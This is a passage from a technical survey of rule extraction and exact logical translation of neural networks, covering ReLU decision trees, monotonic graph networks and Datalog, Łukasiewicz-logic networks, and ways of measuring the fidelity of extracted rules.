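These four rules have a fidelity of 0.875, ten rules give 0.95, and fifty give 0.99. Choosing better cut points can roughly halve the error, but no finite number of interval conditions gives an exact match, because they always divide the square into rectangles and a slanted line must pass through the inside of at least one.

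The number of rules also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a unit has ten inputs and is on when their sum is at least 5, dividing each input into ten intervals would produce hundreds of millions of rules.

Odense gives a general test for whether a division into cells yields an exact translation. Any two network states in the same cell must still share a cell after an update. The cells on the diagonal fail because they contain some points that turn the unit on and others that leave it off. Putting every state into one cell always passes the test, but the translation then contains no information.

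He also proves that for a feed-forward network with continuous transfer functions, a fine enough division brings the fidelity as close to 1 as desired. As in the grid, only the boxes that touch a boundary between two answers can cause errors, and their share of the volume shrinks towards zero as the boxes get smaller. With several layers, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each layer, so making each of these small enough keeps the total below any chosen limit.

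In networks with loops, dividing the states more finely does not necessarily give a better approximation. Odense cites an earlier result that different ways of dividing up the same network's states can lead to descriptions of different computational classes.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so every network that runs on one is finite and has an exact translation. If the two inputs of our unit are pixels with 256 levels of brightness from 0 to 1, then 256 rules match it exactly, one for each level of x₁. On real computers, the problem of continuous values therefore becomes the problem of size again. With two 16-bit inputs, a table for a single neuron can already need about 4.3 billion entries. Odense accepts that exact translation is possible in principle but expects the resulting knowledge bases to be "monumentally large".

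We can also get an exact match by allowing "x₁ + x₂ is at least 1" as an atom. A single rule is then enough, but it only restates the neuron. The rule is short and clear for two inputs with equal weights, but for hundreds of inputs with unequal weights, the atom is as hard to understand as the neuron.

### Turning ReLU networks into decision trees

Atoms of this kind make it possible to translate whole networks. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to turn a ReLU network into a decision tree that always gives the same output. As long as no hidden neuron switches between zero and positive, the network is a linear function of its inputs. The tree tests each hidden neuron in turn to see whether its total is positive. The results so far determine how the earlier layers behave, so each test depends only on a weighted sum of the network's inputs. Each path ends in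 a linear function that gives the output.

With d hidden neurons, the tree has 2ᵈ leaves before pruning. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute y = x² on inputs from −2.5 to 2.5. The network used a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative totals by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero. Many of the tree's 16 leaves were unreachable because they required contradictory conditions, such as an input both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Pruning reduced the tree to five leaves.

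The remaining tree is exact and easy to read. For x above 1 the network computes 3.47x − 2.83, and for x below −1.16 it computes −3.67x − 3.22. At x = 5 it gives about 14.5 and at x = −5 about 15.1, but the right answer is 25 in both cases. The tree shows that the network has not learned that the function is symmetric, and that its answers get worse the further x is outside the range of the training data.

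In a larger network, a first layer of 64 neurons already gives 2⁶⁴ branches before pruning, which Aytekin calls intractable. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses M neurons to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The representation is compact, but writing out the tree means listing all 2ᴹ leaves.

How bad this is depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on along a line in the plane, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 pieces. All other combinations of on and off are impossible. In general, m neurons with n inputs give at most

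C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

possible combinations, where C(m, i) is the number of ways of choosing i neurons out of m. For a layer of 64 neurons, this works out as follows:

| Inputs | Largest possible number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 4 | 679,121 |
| 10 | about 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 64 or more | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) use this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. Before adding a question to the tree, their program checks whether some of the inputs that reach that point could fall on each side. If all of them must fall on one side, it leaves the question out. With a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree grows only polynomially with layer width, although the number of inputs appears in the exponent.

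They tried the method on networks that control two standard simulations. In one, a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, and the network has two inputs, position and velocity. In the other, a cart must keep a pole upright, and the network has four inputs. Each conversion took less than a minute. Proving that a controller does its job was also faster with the trees, up to 21 times as fast for the car and twice as fast for the pole. Chang and colleagues suggest keeping the network as the controller and using the tree only for such proofs, so it does not matter much whether people can read the tree.

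Exact translation is therefore practical and useful for small controllers. The bound helps little with an image classifier that has hundreds of inputs, and every test in its tree could be a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels. If the neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU, that function has no straight pieces, and Aytekin's construction gives an infinite tree.

### First-order logic

First-order knowledge bases have a further limit that comes from logic rather than network size. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem guarantees the larger logical models mentioned earlier, so no first-order knowledge base can single out one infinite structure. Odense notes that continuous values provide enough states to represent one model from each group of models that satisfy the same sentences, but he doubts that anyone could define such an encoding in a useful way.

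Some structures are also impossible to describe completely. Suppose we map a network's only stable state to ordinary arithmetic (the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication). An exact knowledge base would have to entail every true sentence of arithmetic and no false ones. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no list of sentences that a computer could generate does this. If all the sentences on the list are true, there is another true sentence that they do not entail. That sentence is false in some "non-standard" logical model of the list, which has numbers beyond the ordinary ones.

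It is hard to think of a trained network for which this limit matters. It applies only if someone maps the network's states to an infinite structure, and there is no reason to do that for a digit classifier or a cart controller. When a knowledge base describes a fixed, finite set of objects and has no functions that produce new ones, its first-order sentences are shorthand for propositional ones. With four objects, for example, "Every object with R₁ has R₂" amounts to four propositional rules. A string of text is also a finite structure, so the limit does not affect Merrill and Sabharwal's translation of transformers into first-order logic with majority quantifiers.

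## Networks restricted so that their rules are exact

These difficulties may arise only because ordinary networks are unrestricted. Training can set each weight to any number, so the trained network need not be close to a logic. If we limit the weights or the neurons in advance, every network that training can produce may have an exact knowledge base. This is true for several kinds of network, but the exact rules can be numerous or hard to read, and the limits can greatly reduce accuracy.

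### Positive weights and Horn clauses

The simplest case, mentioned earlier, is feed-forward networks of on/off neurons whose connections all have positive weights. These networks match Horn clauses without loops. The four-neuron network from Odense and d'Avila Garcez is an example, since its three connection weights are all 1 and biases are allowed to be negative.

With positive weights, turning on an input can only raise a neuron's sum. Once some set of inputs is enough to turn the neuron on, no further input can turn it off again. Suppose neuron H has inputs A, B and C with weights 2, 1 and 1, and a bias of −2. A alone is enough, and so are B and C together. Each of these smallest sufficient sets becomes a Horn clause:

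*H ← A*

*H ← B and C*

The neuron is on exactly when the conditions of at least one clause hold. If we write such clauses for every neuron, the smallest logical model of the resulting knowledge base is the network's stable state. To build a network from clauses, we can again give each rule its own hidden neuron, as in Hölldobler and Kalinke's construction.

A neuron with a weight of 1 from A, a weight of −1 from B and a bias of −1 is on only when A is on and B is off. No set of Horn clauses can match it, because Horn clauses are monotonic, which means that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Anything they derive from A, they also derive from A and B together.

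So the restriction to positive weights rules out "A and not B" and "exactly one of A and B". If we can add inputs, we can get around this by giving each atom a second input neuron that is on when the atom is false. Subtracting w times B is the same as adding w times "not B" and lowering the bias by w, so we can rebuild any feed-forward binary network using only positive weights and at most twice as many neurons.

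The number of clauses is harder to control. A neuron that acts as a 10-of-20 rule needs 184,756 Horn clauses, one for each way of picking ten of the twenty inputs.

### Graph networks and Datalog

The same idea works for graph neural networks, which people often use to predict missing facts in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts about objects such as "x is a drug" or "x treats y". The network gives each object a list of numbers, initially a 1 for each property the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. In every layer, the network combines the numbers of an object's neighbours by taking their maximum, sum or mean, then computes the object's new list from a weighted sum of the result and the object's own numbers. After the last layer, the network predicts that an object has a property if the corresponding number reaches a threshold.

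The matching logic is Datalog, a language of rules with variables, such as "x is at risk if x is linked to y and y is at risk". The same rule applies to graphs of any size.

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, studied graph networks that have no negative connection weights and combine neighbours by maximum or sum. They proved that each of these networks has an equivalent Datalog program, meaning that applying all the program's rules once to any graph produces the same facts as the network. Because the rules are applied only once, such a network cannot express "reachable by any number of links".

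The result is surprising for sums, because an object can have any number of neighbours, whereas a rule mentions a fixed number of variables. But suppose each neighbour with property U adds 0.4 to an object's sum, and the object gets property V if the sum reaches 1. Three such neighbours are enough, and without negative weights no other neighbour can undo their effect. The rule therefore needs only three neighbours:

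*V(x) if x is linked to three different objects that all have U.*

In a network with several layers, the numbers can take infinitely many values. Tena Cucala and colleagues show that an algorithm can list the possible values in increasing order, so it can find the smallest positive amount that a neighbour can contribute. This limits how many neighbours a rule has to include.

Checking one rule is also easy. We build the smallest graph that satisfies the rule's conditions and run the network on it. If the network derives the conclusion there, it will also do so on every larger graph, because adding facts never removes a conclusion. We then repeat the test on a few variants of the graph in which two variables stand for the same object.

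The full program, which consists of every rule up to a certain size that passes this test, is less practical to extract. Tena Cucala and colleagues say this is possible "in principle". For networks that use only the maximum, they also prove the converse, that every program of a certain tree-like form has a matching network, though that network may be very large. Suppose a graph has one relation and two properties, and the rules reach two links away, with at most four neighbours at the first step and two at the second. Their upper bound on the widest hidden layer is then 4²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ neurons.

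*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends this kind of rule extraction to monotonic graph networks whose outputs go to a scoring function, a common way to rate possible links between objects.

### Ordinary graph networks had no sound rules

R-GCN, a popular graph network, has no restriction on its weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) tested whether it follows any Datalog rules anyway. For each kind of fact the network can predict, they looked for a pattern of extra facts that lowers the network's score. If such a pattern exists, adding enough copies of it will push the score below the threshold, whatever conditions a rule lists, so no Datalog rule that concludes that kind of fact can be sound.

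They found such a pattern for every kind of fact in every experiment with ordinary R-GCNs. Some of the data should have made rules easy to learn. They had added the consequences of simple rules, such as "if R holds between x and y, then so does S", to two standard knowledge graphs, one based on WordNet and the other on Freebase. In one version, most of the positive examples followed from such rules. The network was 99.66% accurate on this version but still had no sound rules.

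This result depends on a strict definition of soundness, which requires a rule to hold on every possible graph, including one in which an object has an absurd number of extra neighbours. The high accuracy suggests that the network nearly always follows the added rules on graphs like those in the test data. So the experiment shows that no Datalog rule holds without exception, but the network may still have learned something resembling the rules. Morris and colleagues list looser definitions of soundness as future work.

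They also trained a restricted version, setting all negative weights to zero after every training step:

| Graph and added rules | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Added rules without negation that became sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, "if R then S" | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| Freebase, "if R then S" | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| Freebase, "if R(x, y) then R(y, x)" | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
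| WordNet, "if R then S" plus rules with negation | 89.0% | 66.87% | 52% |
| WordNet, longer rules plus rules with negation | 83.32% | 62.74% | 50% |

When none of the added rules contained a negation, the restriction barely reduced performance and often improved it. When some of them did, it lowered performance by more than 20 percentage points. In the last row, the restricted network found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its positive predictions were correct, apparently because it had learned the rules without their negations.

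Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise, training networks in which more than half of the outputs had to be monotonic, but it did not help much. On the data in the fourth row, accuracy was 69.59%, less than three points higher than with no negative weights, and only 30% of the added rules without negation were sound.

On the standard NELLv1 benchmark, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 91.94% with the restriction, but this gain may come mostly from where the thresholds happened to fall. Morris and colleagues point out that the validation data contained few examples suitable for choosing a threshold. A measure of accuracy that does not depend on the threshold fell slightly on those data, from 0.080 to 0.074.

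### Averages break the correspondence

Non-negative weights do not guarantee exact rules if the network takes the mean over an object's neighbours. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, describe such a network that gives an object a property exactly when at least half of its neighbours have it. Adding a neighbour without the property can reverse the answer, even though no weight is negative. Ordinary first-order logic cannot express "at least half", so no first-order program matches this network exactly. The majority quantifiers used for transformers could express "at least half".

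The monotonic rules that remain sound for such networks are very simple. Suppose the rule "x has B if at least three of its neighbours have A" is sound. We can keep adding neighbours without A until the original three have almost no effect on the mean, and the network must still give x the property B. So the rule "x has B if it has any neighbour at all" is also sound. In general, Morris and Horrocks prove that simple rules cover every sound rule in a broad monotonic class. The conditions of these simple rules involve only the object's own properties and whether it has a neighbour of some kind.

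To explain each prediction, they use a richer set of first-order rules, which always contains a suitable sound rule. In their experiments, restricting mean networks to non-negative weights left performance about the same or improved it. Some of the sound rules were nonsensical despite good test results, so an engineer who read them would find a fault that the accuracy figure had not revealed.

### Łukasiewicz networks

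Another approach keeps negative weights but allows only a few values. It uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not x" has the value 1 − x, and the logic has its own versions of "and" and "or":

x ⊗ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)

For values of exactly 0 or 1, these are the usual "and" and "or". Both also have the form of a neuron that computes a weighted sum and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, builds networks from such neurons and trains them so that every connection weight ends up at −1, 0 or 1. A weight of −1 negates its input. If p inputs have a weight of 1 and n inputs have a weight of −1, the neuron computes

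- the "and" of all these literals if the bias is 1 − p;
- the "or" of all these literals if the bias is n.

If every neuron fits one of these two cases, the whole network is a formula, and one can read it off layer by layer.

Training normally produces fractional weights, so Leandro compares three ways of making them whole numbers. The first is the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a fast training method for small networks, but its weights may not end close enough to whole numbers. The straight-through method calculates the output with rounded weights but adjusts an unrounded copy. It rounds weights above 1/3 to 1, those below −1/3 to −1, and the rest to 0. The proximal method adds penalties to the training error, including one proportional to w²(1 − w²). Between −1 and 1, this penalty is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and largest near ±0.71. Towards the end of training, a smooth function also pulls the weights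 closer to whole numbers before the final rounding.

Leandro also adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and combine it with the layer's output. The neuron that combines them has two inputs of weight 1. It computes "or" with a bias of 0 and "and" with a bias of −1, and any other whole-number bias would make its output constant. The combining neurons therefore always have an exact reading, but the neurons inside the layer may not. On heart-disease data, nine of ten Levenberg–Marquardt runs reached whole numbers with skip connections, and none of ten did without them.

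Whole-number weights do not guarantee that a neuron fits either case. A neuron with three inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −1 is a 2-of-3 rule when its inputs are 0 or 1. An "and" of three inputs would need a bias of −2, and an "or" would need 0. Leandro's procedure tries splitting such a neuron into pairs, for example (x ⊗ y) ⊕ z, and keeps the candidate with the highest score:

λ = exp(−average absolute error)

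This candidate is wrong on one of the eight on/off inputs, the one where only z is on. Its average error is 1/8, so λ is about 0.88. A perfect match scores 1. Here λ is close to the share of inputs the candidate gets right, but it overstates that share for worse candidates. One that is wrong on half of the inputs still scores 0.61, and one that is wrong on all of them scores 0.37.

Leandro tested the three methods on six small datasets with ten runs each:

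| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt with skip connections | Straight-through | Proximal | Levenberg–Marquardt runs that reached whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

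The other two methods reached whole numbers in every run. These accuracies are low, since guessing would already score 50% on MONK-1, where the two classes are equally common. On five of the six datasets, the proximal method gave the same constant answer in all ten runs. Leandro gives no results for ordinary networks, but in the 1991 comparison that introduced the MONK problems, ordinary networks got every test example right on MONK-1 and MONK-2.

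Much of this loss seems to come from training rather than from limits on what the restricted networks can express. Leandro also generated truth tables from two known formulas that such a network can represent exactly. The Levenberg–Marquardt method recovered one formula in only one of ten runs and the other in five.

The best result is a formula from one run on MONK-3, which describes imaginary robots:

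*not (body shape ⊕ jacket colour)*

Leandro reports that every neuron in this network had an exact reading and that the formula classified 97.2% of the test robots correctly. He attributes the other 2.8% to noise in the data, but MONK-3 has noise only in its training examples. The MONK-3 rule accepts a robot if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. If the formula's two atoms stand for "octagonal" and "blue", it captures only the first half of this rule. It would then misclassify the octagonal robots with a green jacket and a sword, which make up 12 of the 432 test robots, or 2.8%. Because the formula has perfect fidelity to the network, its errors on the test robots mean that the network had not learned the whole rule.

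For heart disease, Leandro presents a formula that uses five of the 22 available features and has an accuracy of 85.0%. The formula comes from a proximal run, but the results table lists 60.0% for that method, with no variation between runs. The two figures cannot both describe the same ten runs, so the 85.0% is weak evidence.

### Is the fidelity gap irreducible?

Leandro contrasts these networks with methods that extract rules after ordinary training. He says those methods have an "irreducible fidelity gap" because a neuron computing a weighted sum is not, in general, a connective of two-valued logic such as "and" or "or".

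Taken literally, the claim is false, because a neuron that is not a single connective can still be equivalent to a longer formula. Any network with finitely many possible inputs can at least be written exactly as a lookup table, and Shi and colleagues' decision diagrams match their binary networks exactly.

Łukasiewicz logic itself provides another counterexample. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that turns a finished ReLU network into an exact formula, provided that its inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the weights can be any whole numbers. The algorithm first replaces each ReLU neuron with one or more neurons that cut off at both 0 and 1. It then takes each neuron apart one unit of weight at a time. If f is the neuron's weighted sum, σ cuts a value off at 0 and 1, and x is an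 input with a positive weight, then

σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊗ σ(f − x + 1)

For the 2-of-3 neuron, f is x + y + z − 1. Removing x leaves y + z − 1 in the first bracket, which gives y ⊗ z, and y + z in the last term, which gives y ⊕ z. The result is

(x ⊕ (y ⊗ z)) ⊗ (y ⊕ z)

This formula is exact for all values between 0 and 1, so the approximation with a λ of 0.88 was unnecessary. Finally, the algorithm joins the neurons' formulas layer by layer.

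Zhang and Bölcskei extend the method to fractional weights, but the formulas can become very long. If the absolute values of a neuron's whole-number weights add up to m, its formula contains at most 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of atoms. The limit is 7 for the 2-of-3 neuron and about a million if m is 20. A neuron with weights of 0.37 and 0.58 first becomes 100 neurons with weights of 37 and 58, and the limit for each is about 4 × 10²⁸. These are upper bounds, so shorter formulas may exist. For arbitrary real weights, Zhang and Bölcskei add an operation that multiplies a truth value by a constant. The formula then contains fractions of the network's weights and may be no easier to understand than the network.

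The formula's length also depends on how the network is built. Zhang and Bölcskei tried a zigzag function made of 32 straight pieces. A deep network for this function gives a formula with 1,024 occurrences of its one atom, while a network with a single hidden layer gives one with roughly 10¹⁹. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) avoids one long formula by keeping a separate formula for each part of the network and linking them in the same layers as the network.

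*Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) removes the requirement that values lie between 0 and 1. It proves that ReLU networks with fractional weights have the same expressive power as Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every fraction from 0 to 1, once the network's values are scaled to fit that range.

Leandro's claim is more plausible if it is about short rules. A readable formula for an ordinary trained network usually won't match the network exactly. A restricted network avoids this mismatch but may fit the data less well, as in the WordNet experiment, where accuracy fell from 89.0% to 66.87%.

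## Approximate knowledge bases and how fidelity is measured

Most networks that need explaining have unrestricted weights, and it is too late to restrict them by the time anyone wants rules. Rule extraction leaves the network unchanged and looks for a knowledge base that agrees with it most of the time. Because this agreement is not exact, it has to be defined.

### Rules, facts and fidelity

In Odense's account, an extraction method assigns a knowledge base to each network state, as a symbolic encoding does. The knowledge base usually combines general rules about the whole network with facts about the particular state.

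Suppose an engineer extracts the rule "Y if and only if X₁" and then gives the network an input with X₁ off and X₂ and X₃ on. The knowledge base for this input consists of the rule and the facts "not X₁", "X₂" and "X₃", so it entails "not Y". The network may still turn Y on. An exact encoding rules out this mismatch, but rule extraction allows it and measures how often it happens.

Odense's measure is the share of initial states from which the network satisfies the knowledge base:

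fidelity = (1 / Vol(I)) ∫ χ(x) dx

Here I is the set of initial states, Vol(I) is its volume, and the integral runs over I. The function χ(x) is 1 if the network satisfies the knowledge base when it starts from x, and 0 otherwise. If there are finitely many initial states, fidelity is the fraction of them from which the network satisfies the knowledge base.

The result depends on how we run the network. When it runs freely, the four-neuron network from the first section settles in (1, 0, 1, 1) from every starting state, so any fixed set of sentences scores either 0 or 1. For a feed-forward network, the formula is informative only if we clamp the inputs, so that each input pattern leads to its own stable state. We clamp the inputs in all the examples below unless we say otherwise.

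### A neuron that no single M-of-N rule matches

A neuron Y has three on/off inputs with weights 2, 0.6 and 0.6, and a bias of −1. It uses the step function.

| X₁, X₂, X₃ | Total | Neuron | "Y if and only if X₁" | "Y if and only if 2 of {X₁, X₂, X₃}" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −1 | off | off | off |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.4 | off | off | off |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.4 | off | off | off |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.2 | on | **off** | on |
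| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | on | on | **off** |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.6 | on | on | on |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.6 | on | on | on |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | on | on | on |

The neuron turns on when X₁ is on, or when X₂ and X₃ are both on. No single M-of-N rule over distinct literals computes this. The rule would have to list X₁, X₂ and X₃ without negations, because all three inputs matter and turning one on never turns the neuron off. Adding both a literal and its negation would not help, because exactly one of the two always holds. Such a rule treats the three inputs alike, but only X₁ can turn the neuron on by itself. If a rule could list X₁ twice, 2-of-{X₁, X₁, X₂, X₃} would match the neuron exactly.

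Each of the two rules in the table matches the neuron on seven of the eight patterns, a fidelity of 0.875. The first rule differs from the neuron only at (0, 1, 1), and the second only at (1, 0, 0).

### Three sources of error

Odense divides the errors of extracted rules into three kinds by source. Structural error comes from the extraction algorithm, which may search only some forms of rule or miss the best rule of the right form. The 2-of-3 rule's error is structural because the neuron has an exact rule with only three literals, but a search limited to single M-of-N rules cannot find it.

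Complexity error comes from a limit on how complicated the rules may be. If a rule can have only one condition, the best is "Y if and only if X₁", and no algorithm can improve on its fidelity of 0.875. Odense measures a rule's complexity by writing it as an "or" of conjunctions and counting the literals. An M-of-N rule has a complexity of M × C(N, M), which is 6 for the 2-of-3 rule. The 2-of-3 rule is therefore twice as complex as the exact rule but less faithful.

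Compression error comes from replacing continuous values with a few discrete ones. Suppose the three inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and we replace each with the atom "this input is at least 0.5". The atoms divide the inputs into eight cells. In the four cells where x₁ is at least 0.5, the neuron is always on. Each of the other four contains some points where it is on and some where it is off, so any rule over these atoms makes mistakes there. Assigning each cell the neuron's more common output there gives a fidelity of about 0.848, the highest possible with these three atoms.

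The best rule in this case is 1-of-3, which agreed with the neuron on only six of the eight on/off patterns. The rule that was exact for on/off inputs, "X₁, or both X₂ and X₃", now has a fidelity of about 0.798. For example, the neuron is on for 60% of the points in the cell where x₁ and x₂ are low and x₃ is high. Finer cut points reduce the compression error, but they also add atoms, which can increase the complexity error if the rules have to stay short.

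Odense regards compression and structural error as consequences of the chosen representation and algorithm, and complexity error as a property of the network itself. But a network's complexity depends on how we count it. The network that detects an odd number of active inputs, for example, is complex only if we do not allow rules in layers. The kinds of error can also be hard to tell apart. As Odense points out, when an algorithm returns a poor rule for a large network, we usually do not know whether a better rule of the same length exists.

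### Which inputs count

The two rules for the neuron tie only because the formula gives all eight patterns equal weight. Suppose that in practice (0, 1, 1) occurs with probability 0.40 and (1, 0, 0) with probability 0.02. Then "Y if and only if X₁" has a fidelity of 0.60 and the 2-of-3 rule has a fidelity of 0.98. The neuron and the rules are the same as before. A more general definition therefore names the distribution D from which the inputs come:

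fidelity over D = probability that the rules and the network agree on an input drawn from D

Weighting all inputs equally is rarely the right choice. Nearly every possible 32 by 32 pixel image, for example, looks like noise, and nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of natural images. Odense therefore estimates fidelity from a sample of inputs. But if the true fidelity is 0.99, there is still about a 5% chance that a sample of 300 random inputs will show no disagreement.

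*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that the inputs used to judge the rules also need not come from the distribution used to find them. Some methods are meant to explain only a network's output for one input, so the relevant distribution is a small neighbourhood of that input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures this local fidelity by making many slightly changed copies of an input and comparing the network's outputs with those of the explanation. Our neuron is on for the input (1, 1, 1) and for the three patterns that differ from it in one place, so "always Y" has a local fidelity of 1 there, although its fidelity over all eight patterns is only 0.625.

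Choosing a distribution is harder when the network controls something, because its actions affect which inputs come next. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, distinguishes fidelity on the states that the network visits from fidelity on the states that the rules visit when they are in control. A third option is to pick states that matter for a particular question. These choices can give quite different results. In one experiment Bewley describes, researchers trained decision trees to imitate car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the original programs on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. This is probably because a single wrong turn can put the car in a situation that the original program never got into, and that is therefore missing from test cases collected from that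 program.

Even when measured on the right distribution, a single fidelity figure is only an average. "Y if and only if X₁" agrees with the neuron on all four patterns where X₁ is on and on three of the four where it is off, so its fidelity of 0.875 is the average of 1 and 0.75. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) use held-out examples to calculate a separate fidelity for each leaf (final answer) of an extracted decision tree. To judge a new case, they add it to the held-out set twice, once for each answer the network could give. The two resulting estimates form an interval, and a wide interval means that the estimate is uncertain.

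Johansson and colleagues tried this on a network with 91,456 parameters that predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that helps break down drugs. Some leaves of the extracted tree almost certainly matched the network, while others had low or uncertain fidelity. A chemist could rely on the first group as a description of the network and ignore the rest. Each leaf's fidelity is still an average over all the molecules that reach it.

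### High scores that mean little

An empty knowledge base has a fidelity of 1, because every interpretation satisfies it. One-way rules can be almost as uninformative. "Y if X₁ and X₂ and X₃" is true of the neuron on all eight patterns, but it determines Y on only one of them. Odense avoids this problem by extracting only "if and only if" rules, which also count as wrong when they miss a case where the neuron is on.

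A more general remedy is to require coverage, meaning that the rules and facts together entail exactly one of Y and "not Y" for every input in the domain. The pair "Y if X₁" and "Y if X₂ and X₃" fails this test in ordinary logic because it entails nothing about Y on the three patterns where the neuron is off. Under the closed-world assumption, Y is false on those patterns, so the pair covers all eight. Where full coverage is unrealistic, one can report both the coverage and the fidelity on covered inputs. For example, "Y if X₁" has a coverage of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1 in ordinary logic.

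Rules with full coverage can still be trivial. If a network answers "no" on 95% of inputs, the rule "always no" has a fidelity of 0.95. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the rule and the network would agree if each gave its answers at its current rates but independently of the other. For "always no", that is also 0.95, so κ is 0. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies networks for tabular data, requires a κ of at least 0.8 to accept a rule as a faithful stand-in for a network. The rule must also approximate the network's probabilities, come within three percentage points of its accuracy, and still match the network after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. The last test checks for rules that agree with the network for the wrong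 reasons.

Fidelity can also be misleading when inputs are continuous, because a rule can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong for some inputs. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, a neuron turns on when x is at least 0, and the extracted rule is "on if and only if x is greater than 0". The two disagree only at x = 0. A single point has no length, so it does not affect the integral, and the fidelity is exactly 1. This exception can matter a great deal with real data. If x is the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels, it is exactly 0 across a plain background, and the rule may be wrong on most of the image.

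Odense's formula can also be too strict. If we extract one rule for each neuron in a large network, an input counts as a failure when any rule is wrong on it. If 100 rules are each wrong on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, all of them are right on only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of inputs. Odense therefore scores each rule separately in his experiments and averages the results. The average describes how well a typical neuron can be explained, but someone who wants to follow the rules from input to output needs to know how often all the rules are right at once.

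### Degrees of truth and probabilities

Fidelity is also useful when putting knowledge into a network, as a measure of how closely the network matches the knowledge base. Designers at first aimed for exact encodings, but *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes a more recent shift towards "soft encoding", in which training penalises outputs that violate a knowledge base. The trained network often does not satisfy the knowledge base exactly, especially if the knowledge conflicts with the data.

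Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore define a fidelity measure more broadly, as any function with values from 0 to 1 that equals 1 exactly when the network is a neural model of the knowledge base. The earlier integral does not meet this condition for continuous inputs, because it can equal 1 even when there are exceptions. An empty knowledge base still scores 1 under any such measure.

The first of two fidelity measures is for fuzzy logic, where truth values range from 0 to 1 and each sentence comes with a range that its truth value should fall in. A sentence scores 1 minus the distance from its truth value to that range. For each interpretation that the network represents, the measure combines the scores of all sentences, for example by taking the smallest or the mean. Fidelity is the lowest of these combined scores.

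One example uses a two-neuron network that alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1). An "or" takes the larger of its two truth values. "A or B" should have a truth value of at least 0.75, and "not A or not B" should have one of at least 0.5.

| State | Score for "A or B" | Score for "not A or not B" | Smallest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

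Odense and d'Avila Garcez combine the scores by taking the smallest, which gives a fidelity of 0.25. Taking the mean would give 0.625. Fuzzy fidelity figures from two researchers are therefore comparable only if both combined the scores in the same way.

The second measure is for networks whose updates involve chance. It is the long-run probability that the network is in a state that represents only logical models of the knowledge base. Here the example is a network with one input x, which is on half the time, and two outputs y₁ and y₂, which turn on independently of each other once x is fixed:

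| Input | Probability that y₁ is on | Probability that y₂ is on | Probability that exactly one is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| x on | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46 |
| x off | 1 | 0.2 | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.80 |

The knowledge base requires exactly one output to be on, so the fidelity is the average of 0.46 and 0.80, which is 0.63. Odense and d'Avila Garcez report 0.37, which is the probability of violating the knowledge base. They add the probability that both outputs are on (0.16) to the probability that both are off (0.21) but do not subtract the sum from 1.

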